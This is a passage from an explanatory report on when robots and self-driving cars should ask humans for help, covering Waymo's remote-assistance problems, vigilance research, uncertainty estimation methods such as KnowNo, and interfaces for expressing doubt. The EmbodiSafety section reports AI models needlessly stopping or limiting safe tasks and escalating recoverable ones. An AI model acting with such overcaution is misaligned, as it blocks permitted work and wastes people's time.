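Waymo's main remedy was to make its cars request confirmation less often. It had introduced the checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and it conceded that they no longer suited the size of its fleet. By the end of January it could mark a region as having a blackout, which gave the cars more context and reduced the number of requests. It had also set up internal alerts for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company's Chinmay Jain told a city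 hearing on 2 March that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights.

This replaces many small approvals with one large one. Somebody decides once that the region has no power, and every car there acts on that decision. This removes the queue, but also the second check on each intersection. Police officers direct traffic by hand at some dark intersections, as they did on 20 December, and Waymo's cars have had trouble with that. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a November 2026 recall that covered manually controlled intersections as well as closed freeway lanes. Nobody has tied those failures to the change in confirmation checks, but a car that crosses dark intersections without asking has to understand an officer's hand signals by itself.

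Waymo also promised better training for its emergency hotline staff and a system for ranking urgent problems, according to a summary of the hearing by the county transportation authority, SFCTA. At the hearing, the company apologised for the disruption but would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

Outside experts mostly faulted the planning. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software had not failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began having trouble. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that a power cut in California "is not an edge case". Koopman also argued, in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025),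 that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. The city wants compulsory emergency plans that expand as the fleet grows. Waymo said in its filing that the event raised no safety issue the commission needed to address.

Smith's more basic criticism concerns what a car does while it waits for advice. SAE International, an engineering association, has its own scale for driving automation, on which a level 4 car has to manage without a person and a level 3 car may rely on one to take over. Smith argues that a car belongs at level 4 if it keeps moving safely, or gets itself out of danger, while it waits. A car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. An approval step is therefore unsafe if the machine has to wait for the answer in a dangerous place.

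### Remote assistance in 2026

Three weeks after the blackout, a Waymo car promptly received a wrong answer from remote assistance. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the event in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. A school bus had stopped for children, with red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt.

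The car would have done better without its adviser. Waymo and the other companies say their software can disregard bad advice, but a car asks because its own evidence is inconclusive, so it has little basis for overruling the reply. A safer rule could require a second agent to confirm any "no", since a wrong "no" could kill a child and a wrong "yes" would only make the car wait briefly.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, discusses the Austin incident and is based on replies from seven driverless-vehicle companies. None would disclose how often people help its vehicles. The average one-way signal delay between vehicle and agent ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard sets a limit. A slow connection seems unlikely to have contributed to the error in Austin, though Markey's office suggested it might have. The bus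 was standing still, and Waymo's typical delay for agents in the United States is 150 milliseconds. A few tenths of a second matter far less to a stationary car than the minutes it may spend in a queue.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each check took 30 seconds, as in the invented example, those agents could handle 140 checks a minute. The 829 cars in the San Francisco blackout would have used nearly all of that capacity if each had asked for a check once every six minutes. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and that only a specialist team in the United States can move a stopped car. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that the agents overseas, who make up half the workforce,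 need a local driving licence but not an American one. In a statement accompanying its report, the office (2026) announced a bill to set standards for the location, qualifications and connection delays of remote agents.

By August, Waymo was operating in 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), and its cars were still encountering situations for which their software had no planned response.

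### Fading attention, habit and slow takeover

A person who is present and willing to intervene may still fail to do so. People who watch for rare events quickly get worse at it. In Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiment, observers watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that. An owner who has seen the robot deliver soup safely a hundred times has even less reason to keep watching. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in research on automation generally, people become less aware of a machine's state as it becomes more automated.

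Approving each step keeps the person busy but encourages habitual approval. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming assistant approved 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests were surely harmless, so the figure does not prove that users had stopped reading them, but it does mean they had little practice in refusing. If only one request in a thousand deserves a refusal, somebody who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time, so their overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. Airports address a similar problem by inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners inspect. A remote assistance centre could plant test questions among the real ones.

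Taking over from a machine is also slow. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 0.25 m/s, the soup robot would travel about half a metre in the shorter time and finish its four-metre route well within the longer one. A 2019 review of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, often in more urgent situations. That average is not very reassuring, because the slow responses are the ones that lead to harm. Drivers are also already in position with a view of the road, whereas an owner looking up from a phone must first work out where the robot is and what it is holding. Cooperative steering, in which the person keeps hold of the controls, is meant to avoid this handover.

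None of these measurements comes from a home robot, and the size of each effect will differ in a kitchen. They are still reason enough to doubt that a supervisor with a button is in control. Zhu and Cai warn against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control". The same caution applies to the people expected to oversee high-risk systems under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

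### How much control people want at home

Constant approval would be tiresome even if people were good at it, and they do not want the same control over every chore. Yang and colleagues asked 21 people to imagine four versions of one household robot. The first was fully autonomous, and the second learned tasks from the user's own demonstrations and then did them alone. A professional operated another from a distance, and the user operated the last. Participants rated how much control they would feel over each robot, on a scale from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the ratings:

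rating = 3.4 − 0.9 (if the robot acts by itself) − 2.0 (if a third party programs or operates it) + 1.0 (if both apply) + 1.3 (if the user trusts the third party)

The model gives 3.4 for a robot the user operates, 2.5 for one the user has taught and 1.5 for a fully autonomous one. For a robot controlled by a stranger it gives 1.4, or 2.6 if the user trusts the stranger. Participants therefore minded a robot acting by itself much less than they minded an outsider being involved. This complicates remote confirmation in the home, because the person approving the action may be a stranger looking into the kitchen.

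Participants also ranked the four robots for six tasks. For watering plants and fetching the post, more than 90% of those who stressed the low risk put one of the two robots that act on their own first. For feeding a dog and playing a board game with an ill mother, the most common first choice was the robot they would operate themselves, but they disagreed about the second choice. Some wanted a human involved, even an outsider, for the sake of the mother or the dog. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching prescribed medicine, participants overwhelmingly preferred to operate the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last. They would probably feel the same about a robot handling soup near a small child.

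This evidence is weak. The 21 participants were all aged 18 to 34 and recruited from a university campus, and 18 of them were women. They judged descriptions of robots rather than robots they had lived with. None of the four robots asked for approval or offered a veto window, so the results show that people want more control when the stakes are high, but not that a confirmation prompt would satisfy them. Some participants gave a lower rating to the robot they would operate themselves because they doubted they could control it well.

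### When approval is worth the wait

Approval makes most sense before an action that nobody can undo, at a moment when waiting does no harm. The moment before the robot lifts the pot off the stove is close to ideal. With the burner off, the soup can stand for several minutes while the owner checks the table, the route and the child. After the lift, the robot would have to hold a heavy, hot load while it waited.

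The benefit of asking can be written as

chance that the action is wrong × chance that the person notices × harm prevented

Asking for approval is worthwhile when the harm it can be expected to prevent outweighs the delay and the demand on the person's attention. An irreversible burn makes the potential harm large. However serious that harm is, habitual approval pushes the chance that the person will catch a mistake towards zero, and a queue makes the delay worse. Asking about every trivial step therefore annoys the person and also wears out the attention they need for the one important question.

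Approval protects people only if the robot can wait safely for longer than an answer could take, even in the worst conditions. San Francisco's cars could wait safely at a junction for a few seconds but not for several minutes. The person must also have relevant information, preferably some that the robot lacks. An owner who knows that the guest has a bad arm can improve on the robot's choice of spot, but not if the phone shows only "Proceed?" The robot also needs a safe action to take if the person refuses or doesn't reply. With the soup, it could leave the pot on the stove in both cases.

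A sensible delivery might combine designs. Before the lift, the robot could ask one specific question, such as "Table or counter?", and wait as long as necessary for the answer. While it walks, it could announce the exact spot and allow five seconds for a veto, with the counter as its fallback. No approval step would help if the handle began to slip halfway across the kitchen, because the pot could fall before anyone answered.

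## How a robot shows doubt and asks for help while it keeps working

The designer of an approval step decides in advance when the robot will ask, but the robot can become unsure at any time. The soup robot may lose sight of the table's edge halfway across the kitchen, or hear two people name different places for the pot. It must then act on its best guess or ask somebody while it is still holding the pot.

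### Whether to act or ask

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) analysed this choice for office software. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the machine can take the next step. Horvitz's example, an assistant called LookOut, read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was intermediate, LookOut asked the user, and if it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in the appointment. The two thresholds depended on how good or bad each outcome would be for the user, so they changed with circumstances. LookOut had to be surer before it acted when the user was absorbed in other work, because an unwanted window bothers a busy person more than an idle one.

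A simpler rule suits a robot that has a job to do but is unsure of the right way to do it. Let *p* be the chance that its best guess is right, *G* the gain if it is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong and *c* the cost of asking. Acting on the guess is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Asking is worth *G* − *c*, provided that the answer is correct. The robot should therefore ask when

(1 − *p*)(*G* + *L*) > *c*

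Suppose that a good delivery scores 1 and a bad one scores −9. While the pot is still on the stove, asking a question subtracts only 0.5, so the robot should ask whenever its doubt (1 − *p*) exceeds 5%. Halfway across the kitchen, it would have to stop with hot soup in its hands to ask. If asking then subtracts 3, the robot should ask only when its doubt exceeds 30%.

In the second result, the rule only picks the smaller loss, since at 25% doubt going ahead is worth −1.5 on average and asking is worth −2. A designer can improve this by lowering the penalty for asking. If the robot could keep walking slowly while it asked, and that cut the penalty to 1, it would ask at 10% doubt. The robot could also take a more modest action. When LookOut could not work out the date of a meeting, it displayed the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, the soup robot could put the pot on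 the nearest clear counter.

The rule also assumes that answers are prompt and correct. If answers are right with probability *r*, the condition becomes (*r* − *p*)(*G* + *L*) > *c*. With answers that are right 95% of the time, the robot at the stove should ask only when its doubt exceeds 10%. The value of *c* also grows with every minute of waiting, as it did in Waymo's backlog in San Francisco. When nobody answered LookOut, its animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared from the screen, but a robot holding a pot cannot withdraw this way.

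### Estimating the doubt

To apply the rule, the robot needs a value for *p*. It cannot simply rely on a language model's stated confidence, because these models are often confident and wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with KnowNo, a system for robots that use a large language model as their planner. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that works even when the model's confidence is inaccurate, because it sets a cut-off based on how that confidence behaved in past cases.

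KnowNo turns planning into a multiple-choice question. The language model proposes four next steps, the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a confidence to each. The developers run this on calibration cases for which they already know the correct option (400 in the paper). Each case's score is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option. For an accepted error rate of 10%, the method takes the 361st smallest of the 400 scores. In a new case, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 minus that score. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

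Suppose the 361st score is 0.8, which puts the cut-off at 0.2. The owner says "put the soup on the table", and the model gives 0.55 to a spot on the guest's left, 0.30 to one on the right and 0.10 to the counter, with 0.05 spread over the rest. Two options are above the cut-off, so the robot asks "left or right?" If the model had given 0.85 to the left, only that option would have been above the cut-off, and the robot would have gone ahead.

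In return, the method guarantees that the remaining options include the correct one in at least 90% of new cases. If the person always recognises the correct option, the robot completes at least 90% of its tasks. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, because a poor model leaves more options, so the robot asks for help more often. The 90% figure is an average over possible calibration sets, so KnowNo tightens the cut-off slightly to make the guarantee hold with 99% probability for the one set its developers collected. For tasks with several steps, where each step affects the next, KnowNo treats the whole sequence as a single case and scores it by the step with the lowest confidence. Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10 to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

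This guarantee may not hold in a kitchen. It requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, so a robot calibrated in kitchens without children has no guarantee in one with a child on the floor. The 90% figure is also an average over situations, so a robot that delivered soup successfully on quiet evenings but failed at every dinner party could still meet it if dinner parties were rare enough. And a 90% success rate is far too low for hot soup. To limit failures to one in a thousand, the method needs at least 999 calibration cases. With fewer, it keeps every option, so the robot always asks for help.

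KnowNo also does not account for *c*. The robot asks for help whenever more than one option remains, whether it is standing at the stove or carrying the pot past a child.

### What has extended or replaced KnowNo

Researchers still use conformal prediction, but they have applied it to more parts of the robot's system and tried other triggers for asking for help. KnowNo assumed that the robot could carry out any step it chose. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) dropped that assumption in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their system draws several candidate movements from the robot's learned policy and uses a second model to predict where each would lead. A vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words and chooses among them, with "none of the above" always an option.

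Conformal prediction narrows this list as it does in KnowNo. If one movement is left, the robot executes it. If several options are left, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks a person to correct its movement and learns from the correction. In ambiguous situations, this system did 30% better than earlier ones that relied on the model's uncalibrated confidence. In the soup example, the robot would distinguish "left or right?", which a guest can answer from a chair, from "I can't grip this handle", which requires someone to get up.

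*INSIGHT* (2025) measures doubt inside the VLA. Some of these models build a movement from tokens, small units chosen one at a time from a probability distribution. When the probability is spread over many tokens, the model is unsure. *INSIGHT* trains a second network to track this uncertainty over time and decide when the robot should ask for help. The network was most reliable when trained on detailed labels, though coarser labels also worked. *INSIGHT* also tests conformal prediction, but only as a baseline, and concludes that movements extended over time need methods designed for them.

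However, a robot can be unsure which movement to make without being unsure whether it can complete the task. As Yuan and colleagues point out, there are many good ways to grasp a cup, and a policy that is undecided between them may be in no danger of failing. If a robot asked for help whenever it was undecided in this way, it could stop while carrying the soup just because it had two good routes to the table.

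Newer work also returns to the drawbacks of asking. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (October 2026) describes two ways for a robot to decide when to ask for help finding an object a person has described. In the conformal version, the developer picks an acceptable risk and the robot checks the remaining candidates with the person until it finds the right one. The other version searches ahead through possible sequences of actions, weighing the information each would bring against the drawbacks of acting and of interrupting somebody. This is closer to Horvitz's approach and suits the soup example better, because a robot with a full pot cannot take its time checking a list of candidates.

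### Doubt that shows in the movement

A robot can show doubt through its movement instead of asking a question that someone has to answer. People who notice can step in, while others carry on. Slowing down is especially useful because it also gives people more time to step in.

Hough and Schlangen (2017), in *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It*, tied a robot's pace directly to its confidence. Their robot moved puzzle pieces with a magnet on spoken instructions. In one version, its speed rose in proportion to its confidence, and before picking up or placing a piece it paused for

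waiting time = 3 seconds × (1 − confidence)

so a confidence of 0.8 gave a pause of 0.6 seconds. The other version moved at full speed and always paused for 1.5 seconds. Eleven people watched videos of both and rated how confident the robot seemed. Their ratings followed the robot's internal confidence fairly closely in the first version, with a correlation of 0.73, and much less closely in the second, at 0.40. People could therefore judge roughly how doubtful the robot was, at least on video and in a very simple task.

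A robot's pace cannot show what it is unsure about or who could help. *Natural Communication about Uncertainties in Situated Interaction* (Pejsa, Saw and colleagues, 2014) describes an animated head that was designed to show both as it dealt with visitors from a screen outside an office. The system used entropy to measure its uncertainty about who was speaking, what they had said and what they wanted. Entropy is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The system then identified a likely source of the uncertainty, such as poor speech recognition, and directed its gaze, expression and posture at the person best placed to help. A soup robot built this way would look at the owner if it was unsure of the destination and at the guest if it was unsure about the guest's elbow. The paper presents a sample interaction rather than an experiment, so we don't know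 how well visitors understood these cues.

Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, developed a more systematic vocabulary of movements for robot arms. They split the motion of the robot's hand into changes in its distance from the target, which express commitment, and changes in the angle from which it views the target, which express vigilance. Moving closer is an approach, holding still is a pause, backing away is a retreat, and circling at a constant distance is a probe. A fifth element, the twitch, moves the arm while the hand stays in place, which can look like a tilt of the head or a shiver.

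They combined these elements into four movements towards the same object and showed animations of them to 55 people. Participants could describe the movements as confident, curious, hesitant or fearful, or choose "other" or "none".

| Intended state | Movement | Read as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Direct approach with one pause | 47 of 55 |
| Curious | Approach with sideways looks and two pauses | 29 of 55 |
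| Hesitant | Slow approach with five pauses and three short retreats | 34 of 55 |
| Fearful | Four pauses, one abrupt retreat and a shiver | 38 of 55 |

For every movement, the most common answer was the intended one, but people often confused neighbouring states. Fourteen participants took the hesitant robot for a fearful one, and 13 took the curious robot for a hesitant one. This confusion could matter in a kitchen, because a guest who sees hesitation may offer an answer, while one who sees fear may look for a danger or back away. People might also recognise the movements less well in practice, because participants saw all four together and could assign some labels by elimination. They also watched on a screen, so they faced no physical risk.

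In a second part, participants compared pairs of movements that differed in a single feature. Thirteen of the 20 comparisons produced a clear preference. Retreats were the strongest sign of hesitation. Fifty-four people chose the version with five retreats over the version with one, and only one person chose the reverse. Longer pauses and a gentler approach also made the robot look more hesitant. How sharply the robot retreated made no clear difference.

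This last result suggests that a robot carrying soup can back away gently enough not to spill it and still look hesitant. The fearful movement included a retreat at 2 m/s², the rate at which braking spills a full pot. The robot would have to pause less than in the hesitant movement, though, because those pauses totalled more than eight seconds, half the time the whole walk to the table should take.

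### Whether passers-by notice and help

People who recognise a hesitant robot on a screen may still walk past one in the street. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, tested this on a university campus in Sydney with what looked like a delivery robot. It stopped in front of a puddle full of leaves, as if unsure whether to go on, and a pair of binocular-like lenses flipped open on its body. Anyone who bent down and looked through them saw the obstacle highlighted on a screen, with a request for help. Researchers secretly controlled the robot, a common way to test a design before building the intelligence behind it.

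The team chose this indirect method because bystanders have no obligation to help a robot, and because people in earlier laboratory work thought it impolite when a robot asked them aloud. When few people stopped, they added a flag that waved and pointed, and later a two-note beep. The beep drew more glances, but neither addition significantly increased the help the robot received.

People helped the robot 29 times in 15.5 hours. Based on the researchers' estimates of foot traffic, about 13,000 people passed it in that time, so someone helped roughly once for every 450 passersby. On the busiest path, someone helped about once for every 930. Those who helped mostly enjoyed it. They usually told the robot it was safe to go, but four cleared the path and two pushed the robot forward.

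Interviews with 21 people who had noticed the robot but moved on help explain the low numbers. Nine had not realised it needed anything, and three were in a hurry. The other nine understood it was in difficulty but left it alone, mostly because it belonged to someone else or they felt unqualified. Some people took the waving flag for a greeting, and others took the beep for a warning to keep clear. Even most people who stopped because of the flag or the beep did not take these signals as a request for help.

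A dinner guest has more reason to pay attention than a commuter, but may be just as reluctant to touch someone else's expensive machine. It was also safer for the campus robot to be subtle, because it was standing still and holding nothing hot. If the soup robot needs the guest to move an elbow, it should say so, even if that is impolite. It could first slow down and look at the elbow, while its doubt is still small and the guest has time to notice.

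### Asking people who are busy

When a robot asks outright for help, the person may be busy with something else. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, built the robot MICoBot for this situation. MICoBot and a person sitting on a couch share jobs such as assembling a toy car or packing a gift box. Either can propose who should do a step, and either can decline.

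MICoBot compares two costs for each step. Its own cost is the time it expects to take, including time lost to failed attempts. The cost of asking the person is

person's cost = value of human effort × time the person needs ÷ chance that the person agrees

The robot estimates how likely the person is to agree to help from the tone of the conversation so far. Suppose a step would take the robot 100 seconds and the person 20, and the designer counts each second of human effort as two seconds of the robot's. If the person is 50% likely to agree, asking counts as 80 seconds of robot effort, so the robot asks. If earlier grumbling lowers the chance to 25%, asking counts as 160 seconds, so the robot tries the step itself.

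Eighteen people each worked with MICoBot and with a system that left these decisions to a language model. MICoBot completed 14 of its 18 jobs and the other system completed five, and 14 participants preferred MICoBot. However, participants carried out about 40% of the steps with MICoBot, compared with 18% with the other system. This extra work does not explain the whole difference, because MICoBot also did better than a calculated baseline that gave people the same share of steps at random and assumed that the robot's own skills never failed.

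MICoBot also negotiated. People accepted 55% of its requests for help at first and 86% after further discussion. In one exchange, a participant told the robot to cut open a package itself. The robot explained that it could not but offered to fetch the scissors, and the participant agreed to do the cutting. That seems fair, but a robot that keeps asking after a refusal can also wear people down. People would also find it harder to refuse a robot holding hot soup than one waiting to pack a gift. The evidence does not distinguish people who were persuaded from people who gave in.

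In the experiments, the person and the robot took turns, and MICoBot cannot handle a step that both do at once, such as one holding the tape while the other cuts it. In one trial, a participant asked it to lift the toy car so that they could straighten the paper underneath, but MICoBot misunderstood the request and kept talking about the lid and the ribbons. The experiments are therefore better evidence for how to divide the steps of a job than for how to get help in the middle of one.

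A robot that lives with the same people could learn to ask them fewer questions. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated robot that assists simulated people over several days, with 12 chances to help each day. Before acting, the robot decides whether its observations and its memory of earlier days are sufficient. If they are not, it asks about the person's general intention or the particular task. Versions that could ask questions generally gave better help than those that always guessed. One version was highly accurate by asking more often than any other. Versions that had learned when to ask nearly matched its accuracy with fewer questions, often by asking during uncertain periods and relying on memory later.

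Memory helps less when the person or the home changes. If a robot has learned that its owner wants the pot on the left, it may have no reason to doubt that placement until a left-handed guest sits down.

He and colleagues score each version by a measure they call clarification utility:

clarification utility = accuracy ÷ (1 + questions per occasion)

A robot that is right 60% of the time without asking scores 0.6, while one that asks a question every time and is always right scores only 0.5. That ranking may be sensible for fetching a book, but using it to choose a soup robot would be dangerous, because the formula penalises every question equally and ignores how bad a mistake is. The rule for asking would favour the second robot whenever *c* was less than 40% of *G* + *L*, which is true even for the halt in mid-kitchen.

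### Asking, slowing down or handing over

An unsure robot can do other things besides ask for help. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can pick the right response from six. It has 1,092 tasks based on a single image and 540 based on a short sequence of images from a job in progress. The table covers the sequence tasks, with a soup example added for each response. The last two columns show how often two leading models chose a different response from the one human experts had approved.

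| Correct response | Example with the soup | Claude Opus 5.5 wrong | GPT-6 Astra wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The route is clear | 42% | 26% |
| Refuse | Someone orders the robot to tip the soup over a guest | 20% | 32% |
| Clarify | Two people name different spots | 11% | 8% |
| Constrain | A child is near the route, so the robot must slow down and keep its distance | 31% | 30% |
| Recover | The grip has slipped slightly, and the robot can rest the pot and take hold again | 44% | 49% |
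| Escalate | The handle has broken and soup is running out | 9% | 9% |

Both models chose correctly in about nine out of ten cases that called for a question or a handover. They did much worse when no person was needed. Claude Opus 5.5 interfered with 42% of the jobs that could safely have continued, and it called for a human in 22% of the cases where the robot could have recovered by itself. The interference included unnecessary speed limits, which would not halt the robot. But if a robot stopped needlessly in 42% of deliveries, with a penalty of 3 each time, the average loss would be about 1.3 per delivery, more than a good delivery is worth.

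To get a full score, a model had to choose the right response, identify the danger and propose a suitable next action. Claude Opus 5.5 met all three requirements in 61.5% of the sequences, the best result of the 16 models. Setting limits on a job proved harder than asking about it. Even when GPT-6 Astra correctly identified that a job needed safety limits and why, its proposed action or limits were inadequate 27% of the time. A robot with this weakness might identify the child as a reason for care but still pass too close.

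Cui and colleagues then trained two small models on 40,000 examples. The larger one's full score on the sequences rose from 13% to 27%. Before training, it tried to recover by itself in 53% of the cases that called for a human, and afterwards it never did. But it also handed over needlessly in 56% of the recoverable cases, up from 7%. It became safer mostly by becoming more cautious, as the rule for asking would lead us to expect from a robot that gives almost no weight to other people's time.

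No robot moved in the test, which used AI-generated video because staging real accidents would be dangerous. The score also excludes the time a model takes to decide, which would matter with a broken handle.

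## How a person gives an uncertain or conditional instruction

The people around the robot can be unsure too. Suppose the robot needs a trivet for a hot pot, and the owner thinks it is in the sideboard but isn't confident. Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication* that existing systems let people state where an object is, as in "grab the groceries from the table", but not where it might be. So the owner says "it's in the sideboard", and the robot treats a guess as a fact. If the trivet isn't there, the robot has no second place to try, although the owner could have named one.

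*Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction* (Leusmann, Wang and colleagues, 2023) separates a person's doubt from their ability to express it. Its loop has six steps. Three cover how well the person reads the robot's signals of doubt, how unsure the person is, and how well the person can express that. The other three are the same steps for the robot, including its own doubt about the world. A robot's owner can therefore be very unsure but still seem certain if the app offers only an "OK" button. The paper offers the loop as a way to sort the problem and does not test it.

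People express doubt with pauses, fillers and shrugs, and Leusmann and colleagues cite evidence that listeners judge it reasonably well. Software can look for the same cues, but it also makes mistakes. The words themselves can be ambiguous too. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) labels players' remarks, and its scheme counts "Maybe we should press L?" as both hedging and a clear suggestion. An owner who says "maybe on the left?" could be unsure or merely polite.

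### Sliders, heat maps and rankings

Porfirio and colleagues built three interfaces for expressing this kind of doubt and tested them online with 28 people from the US Naval Research Laboratory. The participants were 40 years old on average, and each used all three interfaces. An imaginary robot had to put an umbrella in a colleague's bag without knowing where either object was. Participants learned three possible locations for each object and how likely each one was, then had to convey this to the robot.

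With the first interface, they marked points on a map and set a slider for the probability of each. With the second, they painted a heat map, which grew brighter where they held the brush longer. With the third, they marked points and ranked them from most to least likely.

| Average result | Sliders | Heat map | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 152 s | 141 s | 109 s |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 76.4 |
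| Match with the true probabilities (1 is perfect) | 0.80 | 0.73 | Does not apply |
| Corrections needed to put the locations in the true order | 1.06 | 2.74 | 1.23 |
| Length of the robot's search, in plan steps | 32.3 | 31.3 | 40.3 |

Ranking was easier to use than the sliders and 43 seconds faster. It also demanded less mental effort (2.57 compared with 3.25 on a seven-point scale), though participants did not feel noticeably less rushed. The sliders did not produce a reliably better order. Heat maps produced the worst order, because paint spreads onto neighbouring locations. They also matched the true probabilities less closely than the sliders, but that difference was too small to be conclusive.

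The last row of the table comes from a simulation. The planner assumed that each object was in its most likely location and sent the robot there. If the object was missing, the robot tried the next most likely location, and when no suggestions were left, it searched the nearest unvisited places. Searches were longest with the rankings, but no two interfaces differed reliably. Porfirio and colleagues suspect that the blurred heat maps helped by making the robot look around the marked spot as well as at it. The planner used the probabilities only to order the locations, so the exact numbers could have little effect on the search.

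All of these interfaces are too slow to use while the robot is moving. Ranking the locations of two objects took 109 seconds, long enough for the soup robot to walk its route almost seven times. Porfirio and colleagues designed the interfaces for use before a task, which in the kitchen means while the pot is still on the stove. Once the robot is walking, the owner has time to say little more than "probably the sideboard".

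### Searching on a 60/40 belief

Exact probabilities matter when some places take longer to search than others. Suppose the owner believes there is a 60% chance that the trivet is in the sideboard and a 40% chance that it is in a kitchen drawer. Checking the sideboard takes 30 seconds and checking the drawer takes 10, in either order. The average search then takes

time to check the first place + chance that the trivet is not there × time to check the second

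Suppose the owner thinks an item is 60% likely to be in the sideboard, which takes 30 seconds to search, and 40% likely to be in the drawer, which takes 10. Starting with the sideboard takes 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 34 seconds on average, and starting with the drawer takes 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 28, so the robot should search the drawer first even though the item is less likely to be there. If the owner only named the sideboard, or ranked it above the drawer, the robot would search in the slower order. Starting with the sideboard is faster only if the owner is more than 75% sure the item is there.

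This calculation depends on the owner's numbers being well calibrated, meaning that things the owner calls 60% likely are true about 60% of the time. The interface study could not test this because participants copied probabilities from a description. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) collected people's confidence in their own image labels and found that people differed in calibration and tended to round their numbers. The numbers also strongly affected how much a person's corrections helped the AI models. When the researchers set uncertain answers to zero, the models could no longer distinguish "not sure" from "no" and performed worse.

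Bad calibration does little harm when the robot is looking for the trivet. If an owner claims to be 90% sure it's in the sideboard but is right only 60% of the time, the robot starts there and wastes six seconds on average. But if the owner is just as overconfident that the pot's handle will hold, the pot could scald somebody. A robot can reasonably use people's stated confidence to choose where to look first, but not to skip a safety check. It could lift the pot a centimetre above the stove to test the handle, however sure the owner sounds.

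### "About equal" as an answer

People can also be unsure what they want. Robots often learn preferences by showing someone two movements and asking which is better. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Hardly anyone could tell the difference, but a person who has to choose will pick one, and the robot will learn from the answer.

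Their model gives each movement a reward *R*, a number for how much the person likes it. In a forced choice between A and B,

chance of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*R*_B − *R*_A))

Adding an "about equal" option requires a threshold δ for the smallest difference the person notices. The chances become

chance of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ + *R*_B − *R*_A))

chance of "about equal" = (e^(2δ) − 1) × chance of choosing A × chance of choosing B

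Suppose the soup robot asks the guest whether to put the pot on the left or the right. The robot starts by assuming it is equally likely that the guest strongly prefers the left (a difference of 3 in reward), prefers the right just as strongly, or has no preference. The guest doesn't mind, but has to choose and says "left". The robot then puts the chance of a strong preference for the left at 64% and the chance of no preference at 33%, so it might pass closer to the child to reach the left side. If the guest has the extra option of answering "about equal" and chooses it, the robot puts the chance of no preference at 70%, with δ set to 1.

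In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, the extra option consistently reduced wrong answers. However, the simulated users behaved exactly as the formulas predict, and the experiments with real people required a choice, without the extra option. Those experiments, with 15 people in simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot, supported a different improvement, in which the robot asked questions when it could not predict the answer but the person could probably answer confidently. Participants found these questions easier. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replaced the choice with a slider for showing how much better one movement is than another, and two user studies suggested that robots learn more effectively this way.

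Like the maps and sliders, these comparisons are better made before the task than during it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) used them to learn how a robot should carry a mug near a person and a laptop. It showed the movements only in simulation because trying arbitrary movements on a real robot is unsafe.

### Turning a condition into a limit

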